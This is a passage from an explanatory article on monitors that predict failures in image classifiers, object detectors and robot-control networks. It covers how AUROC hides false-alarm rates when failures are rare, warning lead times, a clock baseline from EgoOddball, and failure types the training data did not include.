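| AUROC, full method | 93.9 | 85.6 | 81.4 |
| AUROC, best earlier method tested | 91.7 | 80.6 | 77.6 |
| AUROC without stage 2 | 90.8 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| AUROC without stage 3 | 82.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| AUROC, plain embeddings, no SAE | 77.6 | 68.2 | 64.6 |
| False-positive rate at 95% true positives | 32.0% | 55.5% | 64.6% |

The study doesn't specify whether "positive" means a predicted error. If it does, catching 95% of the errors on ImageNet means also flagging almost two thirds of the correct answers.

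The full method beats plain embeddings by 16 to 17 points. The SAE version leads by about five points before stage 3, and adjusting the SAE with error labels adds the other 11 or 12. A fairer comparison would give the plain embeddings an extra trainable layer of the same size, but the study doesn't include this test. Keeping only 300 features makes little difference, since using all 49,152 lowered accuracy over the four outcomes by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

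For road use, the test images are the larger limitation. The errors on unfamiliar data come from four artificial corruptions: speckle noise, blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. The predictor was trained on the same four, and the combined AUROC also includes errors from deliberate attacks. The study didn't test sun in the lens, blank walls or pale trucks, so its scores provide no direct evidence about natural glare or plain obstacles. Averaging over patches could also keep the features of small obstacles out of the top 300.

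When CLIP was wrong, fewer of its most frequently active features were specific to particular classes, and more responded to many classes or to a general style. For ordinary errors, the number of these ambiguous features among the top 1,000 rose from 297 to 414. An engineer could infer from this that a picture was ambiguous to CLIP, but not whether glare was the reason.

### A good score and mostly false alarms

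Suppose a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95, higher than any of the results so far, watches a detector that fails on one frame in 1,000. Its scores for failures and for correct frames follow bell curves of equal width, with the average for failures 2.33 standard deviations higher. A million frames, about 28 hours of driving at ten frames a second, would contain 1,000 failures. The table compares four thresholds, measured in standard deviations above the average for correct frames.

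| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 900 | about 147,000 | 0.6% |
| 2.33 | 500 | about 9,900 | 4.8% |
| 3.09 | 224 | about 1,000 | 18% |
| 3.72 | 82 | about 100 | 45% |

At the second threshold, the monitor misses half of the failures and still gives six false alarms a minute. Even at the strictest threshold, most warnings are false. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it compares one failure with one correct frame at a time, while on the road there are 999 correct frames for every failure.

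The same imbalance distorts the predictor's probabilities if it was trained on equal numbers of failures and correct frames. An output of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 only if half of all frames are failures. To correct this for the road, the developer multiplies the odds by the real ratio of failures to correct frames, 1 to 999. This gives odds of about 0.009, or a 0.9% chance of failure.

How high the chance has to be depends on what the car does about it. If acting brings a benefit B when the detector is failing and costs C when it isn't, the car should act when

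p > C / (B + C),

where p is the corrected probability of failure. Suppose slowing down gently does 50 times as much good in a real failure as it does harm in a false alarm. The car should then slow down when p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If the ratio is only 4 for an abrupt handover, which can itself cause a crash, p has to exceed 20%. A monitor that is too unreliable to hand over control may therefore still be useful for increasing the distance to the car in front.

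Requiring several high scores in a row also reduces false alarms, but it delays real ones. The reduction is much smaller than it would be if frames were independent, because an odd shadow that causes a false alarm in one video frame will probably cause one in each of the next ten. If frames were independent and 1% of correct frames scored too high, three in a row would do so by chance once in a million.

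The monitor is more useful where failures are common. In the earlier glare example, the detector failed in 30% of cases with a pale vehicle in front of a low sun. In 1,000 such cases, the second threshold would catch 150 of the 300 failures and give about seven false alarms, so 96% of warnings would be correct. That percentage is optimistic, because correct frames with glare will also have higher scores than ordinary ones. But the car can calculate the sun's position, so it can use a lower threshold whenever the sun is low and ahead.

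### Whether the warning comes in time

A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres for each second a warning is delayed. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise a visual obstruction such as fog after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it disengages. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system can't recognise at all. AUROC on single frames doesn't measure these delays or identify those conditions.

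Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether their monitor could predict a missed object in a later frame. Its AUROC was 0.668 at 2.5 seconds ahead, slightly below the 0.692 it reached for the current frame with the same settings. As the researchers acknowledge, the test doesn't show that the monitor would have warned before the first miss, because an object that the detector misses now may still be missed 2.5 seconds later.

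Researchers have measured timing in more detail on robot arms. The results apply only partly to vision systems, because a robot's control network can fail even when it perceives the scene correctly, for instance by closing the gripper too early.

Rogers and colleagues measured warnings against a point of no return. To estimate the chance of recovery, they restored saved states from a simulated attempt and let the robot continue from each one several times. The point of no return is the first tested state where the estimated chance of recovery was at most 10% and remained so at every later tested state. A warning is actionable if it comes before this point, while someone could still prevent the failure.

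| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures with an actionable warning | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms, but also fewer and later useful warnings. Nearly half of the attempts in this study failed. If only one in 100 had failed, the strictest threshold would have given about 42 false alarms for every actionable warning.

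Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor called MIND from SAE features whose names had remained accurate on new recordings. For each feature, it records whether the feature is active, how much of the time it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on and off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these numbers. In simulation with the control network π0.5, MIND caught 99% of failures, with false alarms on 3% of successful attempts. A monitor using all the raw activations caught 95%, with false alarms on 6%. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.991 and 0.988.

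MIND's median alarm came ten steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for raw activations, so it mostly detects failures soon after they begin instead of predicting them. On a real robot arm, its AUROC was 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, and the uncertainty ranges included chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left the monitor little to detect.

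Because the score is a sum, MIND can also list the named features that contributed most to an alarm, and a language model turns this list into a short note. According to the note for one failure, the network had decided to close the gripper without representing a grasp. In a car, a reliable note identifying glare would help in choosing a response, such as relying more on radar. But with the control network OpenVLA, the notes named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same features.

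Many robot studies also measure early warning in a flawed way. An attempt usually ends when the robot succeeds, while a failing attempt continues until time runs out. A clock that sounds an alarm after a fixed number of steps will therefore flag most failures and few successes without any information about the scene. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) calibrated such a clock in the same way as published monitors. On a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the clock's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) was 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER, a monitor that uses the robot's observations and planned actions. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks, but it never did significantly better on a measure that also rewards early alarms.

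To confirm the explanation, Li and colleagues ran 816 new attempts and scored the clock under two rules for ending them. Its balanced accuracy was 0.965 when attempts stopped at success, but 0.500, no better than guessing, when every attempt lasted equally long. In another 1,248 attempts of fixed length, adding camera information to the robot's own position and actions raised the AUROC by 0.0035, well below the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain. They conclude that neither useful warning at the onset of a failure nor the benefit of acting on it has been established yet.

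MIND does more than track how long an attempt has lasted, at least in simulation. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a rule that sounds an alarm once an attempt has outlasted 95% of the successful ones. That rule fired 49 to 158 steps after failures began, while MIND fired after 10 to 28. Rogers and colleagues' AUROC of 0.81 covers all frames, including late ones, when nearly all the remaining attempts are failures. Before the point of no return, the AUROC was 0.71.

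Elapsed time would predict failures less well on the road, because a car keeps driving after its detector succeeds. But a glare monitor still has to warn earlier or more reliably than an equally simple baseline, such as the share of saturated pixels.

### Failures the monitor has never seen

A failure predictor learns from past errors, so it may give no warning under conditions those errors didn't include. Ahmed and colleagues had a real robot arm stack two cups inside a third. Their best monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup. It caught none that failed on the first, because those attempts ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned. A predictor trained on errors at night and in rain could also miss failures caused by glare.

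A monitor that stores normal activations may catch the unfamiliar conditions that a predictor misses, so a developer could run both, but this would produce more false alarms. If each gives a false alarm on 1% of correct frames, the two together can do so on up to 2%.

The developer can test for this weakness by leaving one condition out of training. For example, they can train the predictor on every error except those in glare, set the threshold on ordinary driving, and count how many glare failures it catches. Repeating this with rain, darkness and plain surfaces gives a rough idea of how the predictor will do in a condition nobody has thought of. *FailSAE* could have left out one of its four corruptions this way. Splitting the recordings at random doesn't reveal the weakness, because every condition then appears in both training and testing.

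Direct measurements of the image can cover the conditions the developer already knows about. For example, a program can count saturated pixels or measure the amount of texture in the car's path. After retraining the detector, the developer has to rebuild an activation monitor, including its threshold, but can keep using these measurements because they don't depend on how the detector represents the scene.
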